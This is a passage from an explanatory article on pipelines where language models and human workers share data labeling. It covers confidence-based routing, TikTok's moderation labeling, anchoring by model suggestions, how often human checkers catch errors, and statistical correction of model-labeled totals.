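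The workers' main contribution was therefore the labels. The filter was supposed to pass on equal numbers of the three types, but workers labeled only 15% of the final examples as contradictions. If the reviewed examples were evenly balanced, workers must have given a different label to more than 12,000 intended contradictions, even assuming that every discarded example was also an intended contradiction. A pipeline that used GPT-3's intended labels without checking them would have kept all of those wrong labels.

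A model trained on this dataset beat the same model trained on MultiNLI, which is nearly four times as large, on all eight outside tests. The gains ranged from about two to 29 percentage points. Liu and colleagues could not afford to test each step separately, so nobody knows how much of the gain came from the workers. GPT-3 also introduced its own correlations into the data, between particular labels and ordinary words such as "second" and "was".

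A more recent study, *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), used experts instead of crowd workers. The experts adopted 60% of the "arguments" a model had extracted, meaning details of an event such as who took part, and this cut extraction time by 25%. The reduction in time is much smaller than the adoption rate, probably because an expert still has to read the source before accepting a detail.

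People can also edit the model's instructions instead of its output. With *CALICO* (2026), a labeling tool, they revise the prompts that tell the model how to apply a codebook (the written rules for assigning labels). One good revision can improve many labels.

### A model labels and people check the doubtful items

When a dataset has hundreds of thousands of items, even two quick looks at each item become expensive. Pipelines therefore usually have the model label everything and send people only the items it labels with the least confidence, an approach that *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) calls the dominant hybrid strategy.

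Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels*, added a step between the model's draft and the human check. A language model labels each text and explains its choice. A second model, the verifier, then uses 150 measurements to score how likely the label is to be right. Of these, 70 describe the text (such as its readability), seven describe the label (such as the probability the model gave it), and 73 describe the explanation (such as whether it is sufficient to support the label). People then relabel the items with the lowest scores.

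Megagon, the company whose lab worked on the study, reports that the verifier was better at finding wrong labels than the language model's own probabilities were. For relabeling, the researchers showed people either the text alone, the text with the model's label, or the text with the label and the explanation. Seeing a wrong label made people less accurate.

In an invented example, a model labels 10,000 items and gets 15% of them wrong, which is 1,500 errors. People check the 3,000 items with the lowest confidence, which include 60% of the errors, or 900. They correct 90% of those, or 810, leaving 690 errors, an error rate of 6.9%. If each human check costs $0.10 and each model label $0.002, the total is $300 + $20 = $320. One human label for every item, also at $0.10, would cost $1,000.

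In general,

remaining error rate = model's error rate × (1 − *s* × *c*)

where *s* is the share of the model's errors that reach a person and *c* is the share of those that the person corrects. The cost stays at $320 in every cell of this table, but the quality varies widely:

| Errors that reach a person | People correct 90% | People correct 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (items chosen at random) | 10.95% | 12.75% |
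| 60% | 6.9% | 10.5% |
| 90% | 2.85% | 8.25% |

If the model's confidence is unrelated to its errors, checking 30% of the items finds only 30% of the mistakes. If people accept half of the wrong labels they see, more errors remain than in the original example, even when the items to check are chosen very well. People can also change correct labels to wrong ones. In the original example, 2,100 of the checked items were already right, and if people wrongly changed 5% of them, the error rate would rise from 6.9% to about 8%.

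Of the 690 remaining errors, 600 are among the 7,000 items that nobody checked. These items looked easy, but their error rate is 8.6%, compared with 3% among the others after checking. Checking them too would be poor value, at about $1.30 for each error corrected, compared with $0.37 for the first 3,000 checks.

### Choosing what people see

These pipelines therefore depend on finding the model's likely errors. *MEGAnno+* (2024) lists several ways to do this. A requester can use the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, train a verifier, ask the model to state its confidence, or reword the prompt several times and check whether the answer changes. In *ACT as Human* (2025), a second model criticizes the first one's labels, and the requester spends a limited budget for human work on the items it flags.

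The requester must also decide how uncertain an item has to be before a person sees it. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets this limit statistically. It gives each item an uncertainty score between 0 and 1 and uses two cutoffs. Items below the lower cutoff keep the answer of a fast, cheap model, those between the cutoffs go to a slower reasoning model, and those above the upper cutoff go to a person.

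To choose the cutoffs, the requester first collects correct answers for a calibration sample of *m* items. For every possible pair of cutoffs, the method calculates the error rate the pipeline would have had on the sample, and adds a safety margin:

upper bound = estimated error rate + 1.645 × standard deviation / √*m*

It then picks the cheapest pair whose upper bound is within the error rate the requester will tolerate. Suppose the limit is 5% and a pair of cutoffs gives 3.5% errors on the sample. With 1,000 calibration items, the upper bound is about 4.5%, so the pair is acceptable. With only 200, it is about 5.6%, so the requester would have to send more items to people. The factor 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence that the true error rate is within the limit. This applies only to the average over similar items, so the error rate for one kind of item could still be much higher.

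Zeng and colleagues tested the method with small open models. It cut costs by 78.51% on a set of mathematics problems, with an average error of 4%, but by only 46% on logic puzzles. These figures don't reflect actual wages, because the researchers priced each human answer as if it were 32,768 tokens (word fragments) of model output. They also used the benchmarks' official answers in place of people's, so the tests did not account for human error.

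Uncertainty scores based on word probabilities gave steadier results than the models' stated confidence. When the researchers used stated confidence in a simpler pipeline with only the reasoning model and experts, solving the logic puzzles cost 22% more than with experts alone. The error rate was just 0.14%, which suggests that nearly every puzzle went to an expert after the requester had already paid for the model.

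#### Labeling at TikTok

*Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that TikTok already uses. The company needs labels to measure how many videos break its rules and to train the smaller models that enforce them. For clickbait, a model estimates the probability of a violation. TikTok accepts the model's label if this probability is very high or very low, and otherwise a person reviews the video. If that person disagrees with the model, a second person also reviews it and the majority decides.

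TikTok set its cutoffs so that overall quality would be no worse than with human labels alone. Human work fell by 27% for sexually suggestive content, 52% for clickbait and 85% for misleading promotions. This range suggests that the reduction for one kind of label is a poor predictor of the reduction for another.

Chen and colleagues' estimate of the financial savings needs a correction. If a human label costs 1 unit, they put a commercial model's label at 0.34 to 0.51 units and estimate that using one for clickbait would save 25% to 34%. Those figures match a calculation that charges for the model only on the 52% of videos where it replaces a person. But the model has to process every video to identify the ones that need a human label. If TikTok paid for all of them, the cost per video would be 0.48 units for people plus 0.34 to 0.51 for the model, a saving of only 1% to 18%. TikTok's own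 model costs 0.068 units per video, so the correction there is small, from 48% to about 45%.

The pipeline never replaces the human reviewers with a second and third model. The researchers explain that another model usually gives the same label as the first, so a vote among models would add little, just as a vote among crowd workers who paste in the same chatbot's answer would. TikTok also has people recheck automatically accepted labels at the same sampling rate as human labels. Without this check, nobody would discover the errors that the model makes with high confidence.

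Average error rates can hide worse performance in some languages. On sexually suggestive content, the most advanced version of the labeler wrongly flagged 8.6% of acceptable videos overall, but 13.2% in the language group where it performed worst. The pipeline also depends on human knowledge. TikTok trained its first automatic labelers on one to five million human-labeled videos for each type of violation, and the later version uses examples chosen by experts.

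#### Two published savings to read carefully

*iWorld-Bench* (2026) describes a larger but simpler check, in which GPT-4o labeled 330,000 video clips and three other models judged whether each label was accurate. The three models disagreed about 61,380 clips (18.6%), and people reviewed those clips with the label and the three verdicts in view. After the review, 98.8% of all labels were unchanged.

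That figure means that people changed about 4,000 labels, or roughly one in 15 of those they reviewed. It is not an accuracy rate, because it doesn't count errors among the other 268,620 clips, where the three models agreed. If all the models misread the same kind of scene, nobody would have noticed.

*A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation Based on Human-LLM Alignment* (2026) estimates that labeling the emotions in about 42,000 lines of lyrics would cost A$87,500 with human workers and under A$75 in fees with a model. It also estimates that sending 74% of the lines to models would cut human labor costs by 70%. But at the paper's stated rates of 120 lines an hour and A$25 an hour, human labeling would take 350 hours and cost A$8,750, a tenth of the published figure. The A$87,500 figure would be right only if ten people labeled every line.

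Unlike the $320 example, the comparison includes the cost of setting up the pipeline. For fewer than 1,000 lines, writing prompts and training models may take more time than the pipeline saves. The hybrid becomes highly cost-effective above about 10,000 lines.

### People and a model label separately

In the third arrangement, people never see the model's answer, so it can't influence them. He, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this arrangement in August and September 2023 for *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*. They divided 200 abstracts of biomedical papers into 3,177 segments, and 415 MTurk workers labeled each segment as background, purpose, method, finding or other. Every segment received 20 labels through a basic interface and 20 through a more advanced one. GPT-4 labeled the same segments, and a biomedical expert supplied the gold labels.

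| How the final label was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority of workers, advanced interface | 44.2% |
| Best method for combining workers' labels | 81.5% |
| GPT-4 alone | 83.6% |
| GPT-4 as one more voter in a simple majority | 58.3% |
| GPT-4 and workers, best combining method | 87.5% |

Every row except the first and third excludes workers whom the researchers removed for poor work. The two combined results differ so much because the votes were counted differently. Most workers were right only 20% to 30% of the time, and in a simple majority vote they outvoted GPT-4.

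The best method, called One-Coin Dawid-Skene, estimates each worker's accuracy from how well their labels fit the emerging consensus, then gives accurate workers more influence. With five possible labels and evenly spread mistakes, a voter with accuracy *a* should get a weight of

ln(4*a* / (1 − *a*))

A voter who is right 84% of the time, about as often as GPT-4, has a weight of 3.0. One who is right 50% of the time has a weight of 1.4, and one who is right 25% of the time has a weight of 0.3. Someone who guesses at random is right 20% of the time and has a weight of zero. Overruling the model would therefore take three workers who are right 50% of the time, or 11 who are right 25% of the time.

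This calculation assumes that voters make mistakes independently. If three workers had secretly pasted in GPT-4's answers, the method would have counted one judgment four times and given each copy a high weight. He et al. couldn't rule out hidden model use, but they thought it unlikely because consulting ChatGPT would have taken longer than clicking a label, which took seconds.

Combining the workers' labels with GPT-4's helped because the workers as a group were better at recognizing findings and GPT-4 was better at everything else. But only two of the 16 combinations of interface and counting method beat GPT-4 alone. A requester without gold labels would have had no reliable way to tell which two, and most of the other combinations would have made the data worse.

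GPT-4 cost $122 and the crowd cost $4,508, about 37 times as much. Much of the difference comes from the number of labels, because the researchers bought 40 human labels for each segment and ran GPT-4 ten times. Excluding the $1,120 spent to qualify workers, each human label cost about seven times as much as a GPT-4 label.

*Double Triangle Annotation* suggests another use for separate answers, in which a human jury sees two conflicting outputs and decides between them. The jurors' judgments are not independent of the outputs, but having to choose should make them less tempted to approve a single suggestion. The jury does not see cases where both outputs make the same error.

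### When a model is enough, and when disagreement is the data

For some labels with an agreed definition, adding crowd workers no longer improves on a model alone. *From Conversation to Automation* (2025) cites studies from 2023 in which models outperformed crowd workers at judging a text's relevance, stance, topic and framing, and others in which the results varied by task and dataset. The comparison by He and colleagues is more convincing than most because they used new texts, screened their workers carefully and tried eight ways of combining the labels. Models have improved a lot since, so the same test would probably favor them more today. A requester still needs some gold labels to find out whether adding workers would help on a particular task.

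Those comparisons assume that each item has one correct label, but many items don't. The researchers examined 200 cases in which GPT-4 disagreed with the biomedical expert and judged 41% of them ambiguous, for example because a segment described both a purpose and a method.

Liu and colleagues found the same in their inference examples. In one pair of sentences, careful readers can disagree about whether a crime rate that fell by "almost half" has dropped by half. When two workers chose different labels, the researchers kept one at random, because existing benchmarks allow only one. They recognized that this discards information about how people read.

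For judgments about emotion, offensiveness and similar qualities, that information may be what the researcher wants. In *An LLM-Assisted Toolkit for Inspectable Multimodal Emotion Data Annotation* (2026), Niu and colleagues found that models' judgments of emotion can differ systematically from people's, and recommended using models mainly to sort items and control quality.

Suppose 60 of 100 people find a joke offensive. A model that labels it "offensive" agrees with the majority and scores as correct, but a dataset with only that label doesn't record that 40 people disagreed. Having people check only the items the model is unsure about doesn't solve this, because the model can be very confident about a joke that divides people, and then no one checks it. Showing people the model's label first doesn't solve it either, since Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara warn in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*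 that suggestions can affect later analysis when several answers are plausible. A researcher who wants to know how opinion divides has to ask several people separately, without showing them a model's answer, and keep every response.

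## Do human checkers catch the model's errors?

Human checkers catch some of the errors in a model's labels, but how many depends heavily on the kind of error and on what the checkers see before they answer. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), checkers noticed 82% of mistyped numbers but only 31% of errors that broke the task's written rules. Other experiments show that seeing a suggestion changes the labels people choose, often without saving them any time.

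### How a suggestion changes the labels

Schroeder and colleagues hired 410 people on Prolific to label quotes from group conversations, including 200 quotes from New Yorkers discussing COVID-19 and vaccination. For the New York quotes, workers chose from 20 themes, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labeled each quote without help. In other groups, five people labeled each quote with GPT-4's suggestions on the screen, shown as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as answers already highlighted on the form.

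A majority of the five workers chose 40% of GPT-4's suggested labels when they couldn't see the suggestions and 81% to 87% when they could. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. The share that all five chose rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% when the form already highlighted them.

Majority voting can turn a suggestion's moderate influence on each worker into a large shift in the final labels. Suppose each of five workers independently has a 45% chance of choosing a particular label without a suggestion. A majority will then choose it 41% of the time. If the model's suggestion raises each worker's chance to 70%, a majority will choose it 84% of the time.

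The experiment had no answer key, so it can't show whether the labels got better or worse. Unaided workers often disagreed with one another, so GPT-4's suggestions may have helped some workers learn how to apply the themes. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident and reported understanding the task better, but they failed simple test questions about as often as unaided workers. The test by Wang, Kim and colleagues in the previous section did have correct answers, and wrong suggestions made people in that test less accurate.

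Even if some of the new labels were improvements, they would change what a researcher concludes. Without GPT-4's suggestions, majority votes identified only four quotes in which someone based a vaccination decision on data, making data the rarest of the personal motivations. With the suggestions, the count rose to 19, and data tied for second most common.

The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much better at the task. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions as text. A developer who evaluated the model against the aided labels would largely be measuring how often people had accepted its suggestions.

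Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) observed a similar change within the same group of people, who first labeled a dataset alone and then corrected labels from a model. In the second round, the labelers agreed with one another much more, and the mix of labels changed significantly. The model's labels showed no similar shift, which suggests that the texts were not the cause. But the labelers saw the model's suggestions only in the second round, so practice may explain some of the extra agreement.

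Results on speed are mixed. Schroeder and colleagues' workers took 54 seconds per New York quote without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, although part of the difference may come from an extra question asking them to rate the suggestions. In *AnnoABSA* (2026), suggestions cut the average time per example from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds, but that test compared only eight pairs of averages. Its task was also different. Marking the features praised or criticized in a text may take more work to do from scratch than clicking a theme.

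### Which errors people notice

Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emission figures against tables in company reports. The researchers wrote the figures themselves, which let them control every error, but told participants that the figures came from an AI. Each person checked ten figures. Only the last seven counted toward the results, and four of those were wrong.

Participants judged about two thirds of the seven figures correctly, not much better than the 57% they would have scored by rejecting every figure. They caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the task's definitions, fewer than the 50% expected from random guessing.

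Participants also did badly when the AI's suggestion was right and they needed specialist knowledge to see why, so the low figure can't be blamed only on too much trust in the AI. On one such table, only 21% accepted the correct figure. Many probably did not understand the definitions, and a checker who lacks the knowledge to do a task can't reliably check it either. The experiment had no group without suggestions, so it can't show how much better or worse people would have done alone.

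In the Google DeepMind experiments reported in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people on Prolific and an AI fact-checker judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. The AI was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, and the human raters' majority answer was right on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, however, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using human answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

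The researchers then varied what people saw on the doubtful sentences. People relied too much on the AI when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence. When they saw only its search results and quotations from sources, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, which implies the people with this evidence were right on about 85% of the 280 sentences. As raters gained practice, however, evidence alone stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of help made them worse.

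In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had less success with a wider mix of questions, including science problems and conversations in which someone might be lying. On questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, people were right 28.4% of the time alone and 38.3% after seeing the model's two most likely answers with short explanations. The model alone scored 37.7%, so the aided people beat it by less than one of the 122 test questions.

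Nearly all the benefit came from people adopting correct suggestions. Seeing the model's answer raised human accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the answer was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. Wrong answers did no measurable harm, perhaps because the study also showed people a second candidate that might have been right, and because people had few correct answers of their own to abandon.

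### Better than people alone, but often worse than the model

People who check a model's work may do better than unaided people but still worse than the model alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They expressed each difference in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

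The outcome depended mainly on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One study in the analysis illustrates both cases. At identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In nearly all the experiments a person made the final decision, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule the AI.

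They also found that the combination did 0.27 worse than the better party alone in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as most labeling tasks require. It did 0.19 better in tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain for creative work was not, and it was based on only 34 results.

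Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a follow-up by the same researchers, limited to generative AI. It combines 1,955 results from 420 papers and finds much the same pattern. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 worse than the better of the two, or 0.20 worse without the outlying experiments. Crowd workers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants did. Combinations did better when people and the AI handled different parts of the task, although the researchers warn that such comparisons between studies don't establish causes.

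The follow-up was itself a hybrid pipeline, in which AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. A model from another company also audited samples of 30 papers and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. That is reassuring, but the researchers acknowledge that models from different companies may make similar errors.

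Human checks can lower quality. If a model labels more accurately than the available workers, letting them overrule it everywhere will probably add more mistakes than it removes. Jain and colleagues avoided this by using human answers only where people were more accurate. That requires the model's confidence to indicate where it is wrong. In Xu and colleagues' data, the model's confidence was almost the same for right and wrong answers, and using it to choose between human and model answers raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%.

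### Why checkers miss errors

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgments to shift toward a suggestion they have already seen. It is especially strong when the suggestion is plausible, as a suggested theme for an ambiguous quote often is. Schroeder and colleagues cite an experiment in which analysts who had seen a model's list of the topics in a set of documents produced different lists from analysts who had not. A checker judges whether the suggested answer is acceptable rather than considering which answer is best, as someone working alone has to do.

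People also miss what the model leaves out. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research on automation that distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. A checker who reviews three suggested themes may reject a wrong one but not notice that a fourth is missing. The same research suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance only when checking the answer is much easier than working it out.

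#### What disagreement costs

Disagreeing usually takes more work than agreeing. Beck and colleagues tested the effect of this extra work by requiring half of their participants to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. These participants made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others.

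A fixed fee adds to the problem because it rewards speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a requester pays $0.10 for each label checked. A worker who accepts everything in ten seconds earns $36 an hour, while one who takes 40 seconds to check each label earns $9. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the careful worker finds nine errors an hour and would need a bonus of $3 for each to earn as much as the careless one. If only 2% are wrong, the bonus would have to be $15.

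#### When errors are rare

Checkers may also become less alert as models improve and errors become rarer. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a review by Parasuraman and Manzey that makes this plausible. The review covered automated systems in aviation, medicine and the military, and attributed complacency to how people divide their attention. Beck and colleagues' experiment can't test this, because more than half of the figures that counted were wrong. They did find that whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong made no difference to how people judged the rest.

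Rare errors cause trouble even if attention never drops. A check improves the labels only if

error rate × share of errors corrected > (1 − error rate) × share of right labels wrongly changed

If a model gets 20 of 1,000 labels wrong, a checker who corrects 80% of the errors fixes 16. If the checker also wrongly changes 2% of the 980 correct labels, they add about 20 new errors, and the data end up slightly worse. If the model had made 150 errors, the same checker would correct 120 and add about 17, leaving about 47.

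#### Asking the same model

A checker who pastes the item into the model that produced the label will usually get the same answer and miss the error, like the judges in the earlier oversight example. Asking a different model helps only where the two models make different mistakes. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, Llama's labels matched GPT-4's better (average F1 of 0.62) than either model's matched those of unaided people (0.44 and 0.47).

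### Correcting the total instead of every label

Researchers often need an overall figure, such as the share of comments that are toxic, more than they need every label to be right. They can then leave the model's errors in place and estimate their combined effect from a small sample that people have labeled. Angelopoulos and colleagues published a general method for this in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference. For a simple average,

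estimate = model's average on all items + average of (human label − model label) on the sample

Suppose a model labels 40% of 100,000 comments as toxic. People then label a random sample of 500 of them. In that sample, the model labeled 40% as toxic and the people labeled 30%. The people's figure is 10 percentage points lower, so the corrected estimate for all 100,000 comments is 40 − 10 = 30%.

The human sample alone would also have given 30%, but less precisely. If the model wrongly flags 12% of the sampled comments and misses another 2%, the 95% confidence interval is about 27% to 33%, compared with 26% to 34% from the human labels alone. Without the model, a researcher would need about 800 human labels instead of 500 for the same precision. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), related methods extend the correction to regressions, and the gain in precision can depend on whether the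 researcher keeps the model's probabilities or only its top answer.

The correction depends on workers labeling the sample themselves. If they copied 35% of the labels from the model, about the share of summaries estimated in 2023 to be model-written, the sample would appear to be 0.65 × 30 + 0.35 × 40 = 33.5% toxic. The correction would then shrink to −6.5 points, and the estimate would be 33.5%.

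| Human labels copied from the model | Correction | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −10 points | 30% | 26.8% to 33.2% |
| 1% | −9.9 points | 30.1% | 26.9% to 33.3% |
| 35% | −6.5 points | 33.5% | 30.9% to 36.1% |
| 100% | 0 points | 40% | 39.7% to 40.3% |

The interval narrows as copying increases, because a copied label always agrees with the model and makes the model look more accurate. At a copying rate of 35%, the interval no longer contains the true value of 30%. The error is negligible at a copying rate of 1%, which is the rate of ChatGPT assistance found across all kinds of study on Prolific.

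These figures are calculated, not measured in an experiment, and they assume that workers copy labels for randomly selected comments. If workers ask the model only about difficult comments, much less copying could cause the same error. In the worst case, workers would copy exactly the 14% of labels on which they would otherwise have disagreed with the model. There would then be no correction, and the estimate would be 40%.

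Anchoring weakens the correction in the same way, even if nobody cheats. If people see the model's labels first and accept half of the wrong ones, the difference shrinks to −5 points and the estimate becomes 35%.

### Rules for designing the check

A requester should first test whether checking helps by comparing the model alone, people alone and the two together on items with known answers, because in both analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues the combination often did worse than the model or people alone. If the model is better overall, people are most useful on the items where they still do better than it, as in Jain and colleagues' experiments.

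Checkers should give at least some judgments before they see a suggestion. *Trusting the Tool* and Jain and colleagues both cite earlier experiments in which deciding first reduced over-reliance on AI. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels speakers' attributes from what they write, shows annotators the model's labels only after their first answer. This kept the human judgments independent and still let annotators use the labels to notice things they had overlooked, such as the clue in an Italian speaker's remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian. The project didn't compare this procedure with showing the labels first. A requester who saves both answers can see how often people change their minds, and whether they change from wrong to right or the reverse.

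When checkers need help, showing them evidence is safer than showing them a verdict. Jain and colleagues tested this directly, but only for fact-checking, and the benefit disappeared with practice. A requester with long-serving checkers would therefore have to repeat the test periodically.

Planting known errors among the suggestions would show how many the checkers catch. Beck and colleagues propose adding such items throughout a task but did not test the idea as a safeguard. Their results suggest planting errors of different kinds. A requester who planted only mistyped numbers might conclude that checkers catch four errors in five, when they miss most of those that require judgment. If checkers catch 60% of 50 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%, while 200 planted errors would narrow this to between 53% and 67%. The requester also has to restore the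 correct labels afterwards.

The advice to pay for justified corrections rests only on reasoning, and the closest test found no benefit. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference. But that bonus is worth only 7.5 pence on average, on top of a £1.95 fee, so paying directly for each error found might work better. The requester should pay only for corrections that a second person confirms or that match a planted error, because paying for every correction would encourage people to change right answers. Planting errors also reduces the bonus needed, which fell from $15 to $3 in the earlier example when the share of wrong labels rose from 2% to 10%. Beck and colleagues suggest another untested way to remove the penalty for disagreeing, which is to have one group judge the labels and a second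 group correct those the first rejects.

Any pipeline that reports an overall figure or a model's accuracy needs a random sample of all the items, labeled by people who haven't seen the model's answers. Without one, scores can be inflated, as they were in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment. Labels from a pipeline that sends people only the doubtful items can't replace this sample, because the model may make more errors on those items than on the rest. For example, a model might label 40% of comments toxic when the true figure is 30%, overstating toxicity by 30 points among the 20% of comments it finds doubtful and by 5 points among the rest. A researcher who applied the 30-point correction to the whole dataset would arrive at 10% toxic instead of 30%.

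Labels that people produce without a model's help are not necessarily good either. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowd workers agreed with the study's other human coders less often than language models did, even though the researchers had blocked copying and pasting. If crowd workers share a mistaken idea of what counts as toxic, the correction will move the estimate toward that mistake. For labels with an agreed definition, a few hundred from trained coders may be a better standard than thousands from a crowd.

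Finally, the requester should record who or what produced each label. A useful record includes the model and its version, whether the person saw the model's answer first, the person's first and final answers, and any tools they reported using. Nobody has tested whether such records improve a dataset, but Schroeder and colleagues' results show why they are worth keeping. Their aided and unaided labels both came from majorities of five people, yet GPT-4 scored 0.79 against one set and 0.47 against the other. Someone who later received either set marked only as "human" could not tell which it was.
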